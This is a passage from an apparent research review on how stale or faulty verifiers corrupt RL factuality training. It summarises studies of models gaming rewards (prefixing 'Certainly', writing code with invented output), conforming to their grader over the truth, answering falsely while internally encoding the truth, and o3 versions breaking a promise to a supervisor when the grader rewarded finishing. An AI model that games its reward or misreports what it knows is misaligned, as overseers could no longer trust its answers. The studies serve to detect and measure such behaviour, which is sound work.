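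Wrong acceptances did far more damage when the models could learn to trigger them. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word before mostly sound calculations, and their accuracy stopped improving once almost every answer earned the reward. Models rewarded for "python" began to write code with made-up output and lost the ability to do the task. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to the rewarded behavior, which is dangerous when it is initially frequent and tends to accompany wrong answers.

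A replaced fact causes both a wrong rejection and this more dangerous error. The verifier accepts the old mayor's name, which is always wrong and which the policy can easily produce. In the arithmetic experiments, correct answers without the trigger still earned the reward, but on a replaced fact the true answer earns nothing. Even a verifier that accepts the old answer only half the time therefore pushes the policy towards it.

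Egashira and colleagues also combined the two errors, rejecting English and accepting "Certainly", with the rejection taking precedence when both applied. Qwen switched to Chinese and stopped writing "Certainly", so it was only delayed, but OLMo collapsed completely. The effect of a combined error can therefore depend on how the model responds to it.

Under the contradiction rule, a policy can avoid the penalty on the mayor question by abstaining. Rewording the answer doesn't help, because the verifier rejects the name itself. A more honest way to avoid the penalty is to name the old mayor with a date, as in "In January, the mayor was X", which is true and supported by the index. Training could reinforce such answers, but only if the policy already produces them occasionally. An experimenter should count them separately from stale answers, because a program that only looks for the old mayor's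 name would mark them as wrong.

Under a support rule, the model usually has no way to earn a reward on new facts, because the verifier rejects every answer. Egashira and colleagues argue that training in a domain where this happens can at best plateau, since the model gets no useful signal. They infer this from how the algorithm works and didn't test it experimentally.

Wrong rejections also occur without anyone adding them. *TinyV* (2025) studied them in mathematics training, where a rule-based checker may reject a correct answer because of its notation. According to Gupta and Joshi, 38.5 percent of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. *TinyV* adds a small language model that rechecks each rejected answer. Training was then faster and reached an average score of 54.5 instead of 51.8, so the wrong rejections had done more than delay the result, though they lowered it by less than three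 points. Most of the wrongly rejected answers could have been written in a form the checker accepts, such as 0.5 for 1/2, but a replaced fact has no such equivalent.

### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

A stale answer is a wrong answer that the policy might already give. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied the same situation in mathematics by rewarding a model for its own mistakes. They started from a published dataset that pairs each problem with a supposedly wrong answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model they then trained. Earlier work had used this dataset to argue that training tolerates completely wrong labels. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16 percent of these answers were right, and removed them with the help of GPT-5 Pro and manual checks. This left 12,769 problems with wrong reference answers.

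Training on these labels gave scores 8.5 to 10 percent lower than training on correct labels, depending on the benchmark. The drop grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 percent when a tenth were wrong to 9.8 percent when all were. Rewarding the model only for formatting its answer correctly worked about as well as rewarding it for the wrong answers.

The training reward was on average 149 percent higher with the wrong labels than with the correct ones, because the model was already inclined to give the answers that the wrong labels marked as correct. A high reward was therefore not a sign that training was working. The model's answers also became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which the reward reinforces mistakes the model already makes and discourages other answers. Given several attempts at each problem, the model solved fewer after training than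 before. The same could happen with a replaced fact. If a policy already names the old mayor in two of eight answers, rewarding those two would make it name the new mayor less often.

Even so, the damage was much smaller than expected from J. On each problem, one wrong answer earned the reward and the true answer never did. J was therefore negative on any problem where the model still gave that wrong answer, and the model's accuracy on those problems should have fallen towards zero. Zhu and Kang measured accuracy on different problems, where the trained model still did slightly better than the original when given one attempt.

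The most likely reason is that the wrong answers followed no common rule. Rewarding a policy for unrelated mistakes in algebra doesn't teach it how to get a new geometry problem wrong. The errors from a stale index do follow a common rule, which is to answer as of January, so they could affect held-out questions more than Zhu and Kang's results suggest.

Zhu and Kang also tested human annotation errors. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected mistakes in 372 of them. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 percent lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. Ordinary annotation mistakes can thus lower scores about as much as the artificial ones.

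### A verifier with an outdated rule

Unlike these experiments, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) makes a verifier outdated, though for access rules instead of facts about the world. The rules decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, based on ten features such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to calculate exactly which features led to each decision. The model in training receives a request, the full rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. The exact reward depends on how well the features it mentions match those that led to the decision.

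One of the faulty verifiers works from an outdated list of access rules with one rule missing. Arunkumar and colleagues call this a "stale policy", where "policy" means the access rules, not the language model. To measure the effect, they took a fixed list of eight rules and deleted each in turn. Deleting the most important rule changed 10.1 percent of all decisions, while deleting any of the others changed 2.3 to 6.1 percent. The training runs used many different lists, each missing one rule, so the 10.1 percent figure doesn't describe them exactly.

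They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps, with eight answers per prompt. It started with a score of 0.731 on held-out cases, measured by the exact verifier. Two runs with the outdated verifier ended at 0.875 and 0.840, and two control runs with the exact verifier ended at 0.838 and 0.905. The average with the outdated verifier was 0.014 lower, much less than the difference of 0.067 between the two controls. When they repeated the comparison with different software and two random seeds, the outdated verifier again did no measurable harm.

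Arunkumar and colleagues say this happened because, even at the end of training, when the outdated verifier scored explanations more than 0.3 too low, it still usually gave the better of two explanations the higher score. Under GRPO, an error that lowers every score by the same amount has no effect. They measure ranking mistakes by the *selection error*, the probability that the verifier scores the worse of two answers higher, with ties counting as half a mistake. For the outdated verifier, this was 0.066 on the kind of cases used in training.

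The selection error lets us test whether this reassuring result carries over to replaced facts. If both the true and the assigned scores are 0 or 1, it is related to Youden's J by

$$\text{selection error} = \frac{1-J}{2}$$

A selection error of 0.066 would correspond to a J of about 0.87. On a replaced fact where all the wrong answers are stale, J is −1 and the selection error is 1, meaning the verifier ranks the wrong answer above the correct one in every comparison. The explanation for the harmless result therefore doesn't apply to such facts.

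The difference arises because the prompt in the access task states the decision, and nearly every explanation repeats it correctly. If the outdated verifier marks the decision wrong, it should penalize all eight explanations equally, so the penalty cancels out. The explanations differ mainly in which features they mention, and the missing rule affects those less often. Answers to the mayor question, however, differ in the name, which is what the index gets wrong.

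Wrong rejections might not change the ranking of some long answers. If all eight profiles of a city name the new mayor and differ only in other details, a support rule that gives partial credit lowers all their scores by similar amounts, so training would still favor the profiles with better details. But if one profile names the old mayor or leaves the mayor out, the index affects the ranking.

Another difference is that the model in the access task could read the current rules in its prompt, so it didn't have to recall them. The experiment therefore can't show whether training makes a model stop giving a fact it learned earlier. It does show that the share of outdated decisions poorly predicts the damage, so researchers should measure how often the verifier reverses the order of two answers to the same question.

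Other faulty verifiers in the same study did cause harm. One that rewarded explanations for mentioning enough features, without penalizing irrelevant ones, gave scores of 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. For the same amount of ranking error, verifiers that scored answers too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too low. Verifiers that scored too high also did more damage in a second set of runs, but the size of the difference was uncertain.

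A verifier with a stale index can move from one category to the other during training. If the policy gives five true answers, two stale ones and an abstention, the verifier scores five answers too low and two too high, so on average it underrates the policy. If training reverses the numbers to two true answers and five stale ones, it overrates the policy by the same amount. A check before training could therefore classify the verifier as one of the less harmful kind when that will no longer be true by the end.

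### Corrections and warning signs

Some training methods try to correct for verifier errors, but most assume that the error rates are the same everywhere. If a developer knows how often the verifier wrongly accepts and rejects answers, an algorithm can use those rates to adjust the rewards. Zhu and Kang tried one such method with the true error rates, and it didn't reliably improve on ordinary GRPO. The earlier example with 3 percent replaced facts suggests why. Adjusting for an overall J of 0.75 makes the updates somewhat larger but leaves their direction reversed on the replaced facts.

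*FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains models for factuality with a document-based verifier and estimates how reliable each verdict is. It removes the sentences most relevant to a claim and has the verifier score the claim again. If the score changes a lot, the verdict depended on the evidence and gets a high weight in training. If the score barely changes, the verifier was probably relying on something else, and the verdict gets a low weight. Three verifiers were more accurate, by human judgment, on the claims whose scores changed most.

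This should help with new facts, because removing irrelevant sentences hardly changes the score of a claim about the bridge's architect. It would probably make things worse for replaced facts. The claim about the new mayor scores low because sentences in the January pages name someone else, and removing them raises the score considerably. The method would therefore treat the outdated verdict as especially reliable.

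The effect on training follows from their formula. An answer with advantage $A$ contains a claim that the verifier scores at $r$, from −1 for contradicted to +1 for supported. With a reliability weight $w$, the words that state the claim get the advantage

$$\bar{A} = (1-w)A + w\,r\,|A|$$

Suppose a good answer has an advantage of +0.5, and the claim about the new mayor scores −0.9 with a weight of 0.95. The advantage for the mayor's name becomes −0.40, so training discourages the name even though it reinforces the rest of the answer. The weighting measures whether a verdict depends on the documents, not how old they are.

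Using a better verifier for some of the steps is more promising. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty verifier with a perfect one. When the faulty verifier had stalled learning, using the perfect one every tenth step was mostly enough to restore it, but when training had collapsed, they needed the perfect one every second step. The model for J gives a similar estimate for a replaced fact. If the stale verifier has a J of −1 and a fresh verifier has a J of +1, the average J is positive only if the fresh verifier scores more than half of the steps on that question. Finding the replaced facts and updating their pages would take less work.

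A developer is unlikely to notice the problem from the reward alone. In the worked example, the average reward under the contradiction rule starts at 0.375 and rises towards 1 as the policy stops naming the new mayor. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that no one can tell from a record of the prompts, answers and verdicts whether the verifier accepts wrong answers, however long training lasts. The same record is compatible with different assumptions about which accepted answers are true.

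Their proofs assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. This one does, but the central argument still applies. If the old mayor had stayed in office and the policy had given the same answers, the January index would have produced the same verdicts and the same updates. Detecting the error therefore takes information from outside the training loop. Moya and colleagues get it by checking whether some of the accepted answers are correct. For a stale index, the check should include rejected answers too. A fresh verifier can do this by scoring a sample of the policy's answers every few steps. The developer can then see whether accuracy on recently changed facts falls while the training reward rises.

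## Telling honesty from conformity after training

If the policy names fewer new mayors after training with a stale index, a verifier with up-to-date information will show that accuracy has fallen, but not what the policy has learned. The policy may have learned to give whatever answer its verifier will accept, it may have become cautious about recent events, or training may have made some individual answers less likely, one at a time. The first possibility is the most worrying, because the policy will repeat the verifier's mistakes on facts that never came up in training.

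### Five kinds of answer

A program can sort the policy's answers about replaced facts into five categories. Each has at least one innocent explanation.

| Answer | What it suggests | Competing explanation |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | The policy still reports what it knows | Training never pushed against this answer, perhaps because every sampled answer was the same |
| Stale answer | The policy answers as the index would | Training weakened a half-known fact, and the more familiar name took over |
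| Abstention | The policy avoids an answer that the verifier rejects | The reward made the policy cautious about everything |
| Old answer with a correct date ("In January, the mayor was X") | The policy has found a true statement that the verifier accepts | Training made the policy hedge more in general |
| Other error | Training damaged the policy's knowledge | The wording of the answers changed, and the program misread them |

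The program should sort each answer by what it asserts about the present. "X was mayor until March, when Y took over" is true even though it names the old mayor, while "As of June, the mayor is X" is stale despite including a date.

Comparing the counts with those from the fresh arm rules out some innocent explanations. If abstention on these questions rises from 5 to 30 percent in both arms, the likely cause is how the reward treats abstention, not the age of the index. If it rises only in the stale arm, the wrong rejections probably caused the increase, but the policy may have learned only to be careful about recent events.

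### Punishing an answer and teaching a rule

A reward can punish true answers without teaching the policy to predict the verifier. Suppose the training questions include 40 cities with new mayors. After training, the policy gives the old mayor's name for 30 of them but still names the new mayor of every city that training left out. The reward has made 30 individual answers wrong, but the policy hasn't learned a rule for predicting the verifier's verdict on other cities.

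Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *TruthRL* that wrong rejections led a model to a much cruder policy of abstaining on almost every question. Their reward is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The verifier is normally a language model that compares each answer with a reference answer. When they used exact string matching instead, it rejected many correct answers for their wording. Llama-3.1-8B trained this way abstained on about 96 percent of questions, answered 3.6 percent wrongly and answered almost none correctly. Trained with the language model as verifier, it abstained on 24 percent and answered 56.6 percent correctly.

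The payoffs are enough to explain this. If the verifier accepts an answer with probability $q$, the average reward for answering is

$$q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$$

which is below the 0 for abstaining whenever $q$ is less than one half. A policy that is right 80 percent of the time, with a verifier that rejects half of its true answers and all of its false ones, has a $q$ of 0.4 and does better by abstaining. It doesn't need to know why the verifier rejects its answers. A stale index could have the same effect on questions about recent events.

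A policy can also learn to match its verifier even if the verifier never wrongly rejects an answer during training. In their vault story, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the AI and the human each represent the vault as a network of linked variables. The direct translator converts the AI's variables into the human's, while the human simulator infers the human's variables from only the camera footage and the planned actions. They say it isn't obvious which of the two training would produce, even if every label is correct.

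A policy that conforms to its verifier should change its answers when it predicts that the verifier will use different documents, while a truth-telling policy should give the same answers. Several of the tests below rely on this difference.

### Rewards for length, format or brevity

A policy can also earn more reward by changing the style of its answers. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with five published factuality methods. None improved factuality substantially over the original model. They conclude that the rewards favor length, format or brevity.

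One of the five, FAITH, trains on questions with short reference answers, and the model learned to give very short replies to everything. Its biographies contained 0.6 claims on average, compared with 27.6 before training, yet they had the highest share of supported claims. After KnowRL training, biographies grew to 29.8 claims, and the supported share fell from 35.1 to 28.1 percent.

The support-rule reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues gives credit for supported claims even if they are irrelevant, and 36 percent of the biographies written by the model trained with it contained such claims. But these claims were about as common with the other methods that gave long answers, so the figure doesn't show that this reward made the model add them. Amatya and colleagues trained with each method only once and for less time than the original papers, so longer training might have produced larger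 gains or more exploitation of the reward.

In a stale-index experiment, a policy that has learned to be brief may leave the mayor out of a profile of the city, which looks like avoiding a rejected answer. But it should leave out the city's population and history about as often. Short, direct questions avoid most of this ambiguity. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a stale index can also encourage brevity by itself, because every extra claim adds another chance of contradiction. If answers become shorter in the stale arm than in the fresh arm, the wrong rejections have had an effect, even if the policy hasn't learned which claims are outdated.

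### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predictions for a replaced fact that the policy could reliably recall before training. "Separate losses" means training pushed down particular answers without teaching a rule. "Caution or style" means the policy abstains more or writes differently, but would still choose the same name.

| Test | Truth-telling | Conformity | Separate losses | Caution or style |
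|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require an answer | New mayor | Old mayor | Old mayor or another error, on training questions | New mayor |
| Score with a fresh verifier | Score holds or rises | Score falls while the stale verifier's score rises | The same, but only on training questions | Both scores tend to move together |
| Ask about affected facts left out of training | New mayor | Old mayor | New mayor | New mayor or an abstention |
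| Describe an up-to-date checker in the prompt | No change | New mayor returns | Little change | Length or hedging may change |
| Add a later date to the question | New mayor | Whatever the stale verifier accepts for that date | New mayor may return | New mayor |

### Forced answers and optional abstention

A forced-answer test asks each question twice, once allowing the model to say "I don't know" and once telling it to make its best guess. Chen, Asai and colleagues ran this test on Qwen3-8B before and after training it with their binary reward. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model abstained on 55.2 percent of questions when allowed to, and its forced-answer accuracy went from 20.2 percent before training to 20.6 percent after. On GPQA, a multiple-choice set, it abstained on 27.5 percent, and its forced-answer accuracy went from 48.2 to 48.8 percent. Training had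 changed which questions the model answered when it could abstain, without reducing its overall knowledge.

Most of the trained model's abstentions replaced wrong answers, though. When allowed to abstain, it answered 44.8 percent of the PopQA questions and got 40.2 percent of those right, which is 18.0 percent of the whole set. When required to answer, it got 20.6 percent right, so abstaining lost it correct answers on only about 2.6 percent of the questions.

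The stable forced accuracy is limited evidence about the effect of wrong rejections. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if any of ten general benchmarks fell by more than 10 percent, and the forced versions of PopQA and GPQA were two of the ten, so a large loss would have ended the run. An average over the whole set can also hide damage to a few facts. If 3 percent of the questions were about replaced facts and the model lost every correct answer to them, forced accuracy would fall by only about 0.6 points. A stale-index experiment therefore has to measure forced accuracy on the affected facts separately.

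The benefits of this reward also vary between studies. Chen, Asai and colleagues used it to reduce the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9 to 37.5 percent. *Only Say What You Know* used the same kind of reward as a baseline and scored long answers by combining the share of supported claims with their number. Qwen3-8B's score barely changed, from 65.63 to 65.76, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 61.51 to 68.10. This score doesn't test forced answers.

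How often a model abstains depends heavily on how the reward scores abstention. The table compares the results of Chen, Asai and colleagues with those Wei and colleagues obtained without retrieval on CRAG, another set of factual questions. Wei and colleagues also tested a two-level reward that, unlike the binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues, penalizes abstention as much as a wrong answer.

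| Model and questions | Reward for a correct answer, abstention and wrong answer | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | Before training | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 1, 1, 0 | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG | Before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG | +1, −1, −1 | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG | +1, 0, −1 | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

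Changing only the reward for abstention, with the same model and questions, raised the abstention rate from 0 to 45 percent. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence of either honesty or conformity.

Neither study varied the snapshot date of its verifier. Chen, Asai and colleagues used one set of saved pages, and Wei and colleagues used fixed reference answers. No published study seems to train a model for factuality against a deliberately outdated or thinned index. The two rewards would probably produce different errors in such a study. If the reference answer were the old mayor's name, the three-level reward would give +1 for that name, 0 for an abstention and −1 for the new mayor's name. The binary reward would give the same score for abstaining as for the old name, so it should produce more abstentions and fewer outdated answers than the three-level reward.

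If the policy fails the forced-answer test, it may no longer encode the fact, or it may still encode it but give a different answer. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) examined a model's internals to distinguish these two cases. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. The reward gave a fixed amount for the answer "derivable" even when it was false, and in some runs the model learned to give that answer almost every time.

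Before training, they had fitted a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In the ten models that had stopped answering honestly, the probe still scored the derivable problem above the underivable one in 92 to 99 percent of random pairs. But the scores for underivable problems had all shifted upwards. With its original cutoff, the probe labelled 55 to 98 percent of these problems as derivable, matching the model's false answers. A researcher who looked only at these labels would have concluded that the model no longer represented the truth.

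A similar probe, run before and after training, could compare statements that name the new mayor with statements that name the old one. If the probe still ranked the new mayor higher after training, the policy would probably have kept the information. That wouldn't distinguish conformity from separate losses, because both can leave the information in place. The result from the logic problems may also not carry over to this case, because those problems contain everything needed to find the answer, whereas the policy has to recall the mayor from memory.

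### Scoring with a fresh verifier

A fresh verifier's score can stay the same even when the policy gives fewer true answers, if the verifier also rewards abstention. Suppose the policy's answers about new mayors are 60 percent true, 30 percent stale and 10 percent abstentions before training, and 30 percent true, 30 percent stale and 40 percent abstentions afterward. Under the contradiction rule, the stale verifier accepts the stale answers and the abstentions, so its score rises from 40 to 70 percent. The fresh verifier accepts the true answers and the abstentions, so its score stays at 70 percent even though the share of true answers has halved. The researcher should therefore report the share of answers in each of the five categories alongside the scores.

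The verifiers also have to use the same kind of source. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for the methods that gave long answers. The subjects' Wikipedia articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web pages had supported. Switching the source changed the scores more than any training method did. If the reward comes from a stale copy of Wikipedia and the fresh score from a live web search, the difference in coverage could hide the effect of the missing facts.

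Even a fresh verifier's rejections need checking by hand. Two of the paper's authors labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic checker's verdicts. Where they agreed, the checker was right about 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected. A fresh verifier that also wrongly rejected true claims would undercount the true answers in both arms of a stale-index experiment.

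### Affected facts left out of training

The most direct way to test whether the policy learned a rule is to ask it about replaced facts that never appeared in the training questions. If the stale arm gives more old names than the fresh arm for these cities too, the policy has learned more than to avoid the punished answers. But the rule may be cruder than matching the index, such as preferring the older of any two names.

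Changes from shortly before the snapshot date can distinguish these rules. A policy that matches the January index will name a mayor who took office in December, while one that favors older names will name the predecessor. If the mayor took office in March, both will name the predecessor. If stale answers are common for changes after January and rare for changes before it, the policy has probably learned roughly when its verifier's documents end.

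A stronger version trains several policies against indexes with different snapshot dates, such as July and the following January. If the policies match their indexes, the first should give stale answers about changes after July, and the second about changes after January. A general preference for familiar names would affect both equally. The point where stale answers begin would probably be blurred, because language models often track only roughly when they learned a fact, but it should still shift with the snapshot date.

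### Describing a different checker

Another test adds a sentence to the prompt saying that a fact-checker with current documents will review the answer. If the policy names the new mayor only when that sentence is present, the description of the checker changed the policy's answer.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) shows that models can learn to respond to such descriptions. In its experiment, Qwen2.5-7B judged whether a user's answers to one-digit addition problems were correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while agreeing with one earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on the evaluator's suggestibility, which the prompt described.

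After training, the model was given a description of a strict evaluator that gave no credit for agreeing with a wrong answer, a level of credit it had not seen in training. It then agreed with 21.6 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 47.9 percent for a model trained without descriptions. The result varied widely across the nine runs. Six responded strongly, while three still agreed with most users.

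Models trained without evaluator descriptions, or with randomly assigned ones, still agreed often, regardless of which evaluator the prompt described. This is a problem for the test because factuality training doesn't usually describe the checker in its prompts. If naming an up-to-date checker has no effect, the policy may still be matching its usual verifier without having learned to link that habit to a description of the checker.

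A positive result could also occur without conformity. Mentioning documents from June may elicit newer facts from the policy, just as a date prefix elicited the newer office holder's name in Hossain and colleagues' experiments. The researcher should therefore test prompts that mention June but no checker, and run every version of the prompt on the fresh arm. If only the description of a checker restores the true answer, and only in the stale arm, conformity is the better explanation.

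### Teaching the model different beliefs about its grader

Capable models may recognize a prompt about a checker as a test and answer accordingly. To avoid this, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) trained two copies of each model on synthetic documents to change what they believed about their grader. One copy learned that the grader preferred one kind of behavior while another party, such as the users or the developer's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The difference in the copies' behavior shows which party's preferences influence the model more.

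Teaching a model about only one party did not work. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership would want it too. Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*. Belief transfer would also complicate a test that uses a stale index, because a policy that learns its verifier uses January documents might infer that users want answers as of January.

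They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. The documents described preferences about harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader's preference more often, whether it conflicted with that of the users, the leadership or a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less when the conflict was between two of the other parties. The increase varied by task, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets.

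In another experiment, honesty conflicted with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
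| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87 percent was close to the late version's rate before it read any documents. Most of the gap therefore came from the other copy, which kept its promise much more often once it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but it failed for the user-pleasing model on three of four sets of tasks. It also detected a change in a version of gpt-oss-120b that another team had trained to cheat on coding tests. That version shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

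The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The synthetic documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs, and the models didn't always recall them during a task, so finding no effect could mean that the documents had failed. The run didn't train for factuality, so it can't show whether a fact-checker's rewards have the same effect.

The method could be adapted to the mayor example. One copy of the policy would learn that its fact-checker uses January documents and that users want current answers. The other would learn that its fact-checker is current and that users want answers as of January. The documents used to teach the copies would name no mayors. If the policy always gives its best estimate of who holds office now, both copies would name the new mayor. If it follows the users, the first copy would name the new mayor and the second would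 name the old one. If it matches its fact-checker, the first would name the old mayor and the second would name the new one. The researcher would have to repeat this with the fresh arm and the model from before training, because a policy might already have favored its fact-checker before it encountered the stale index.
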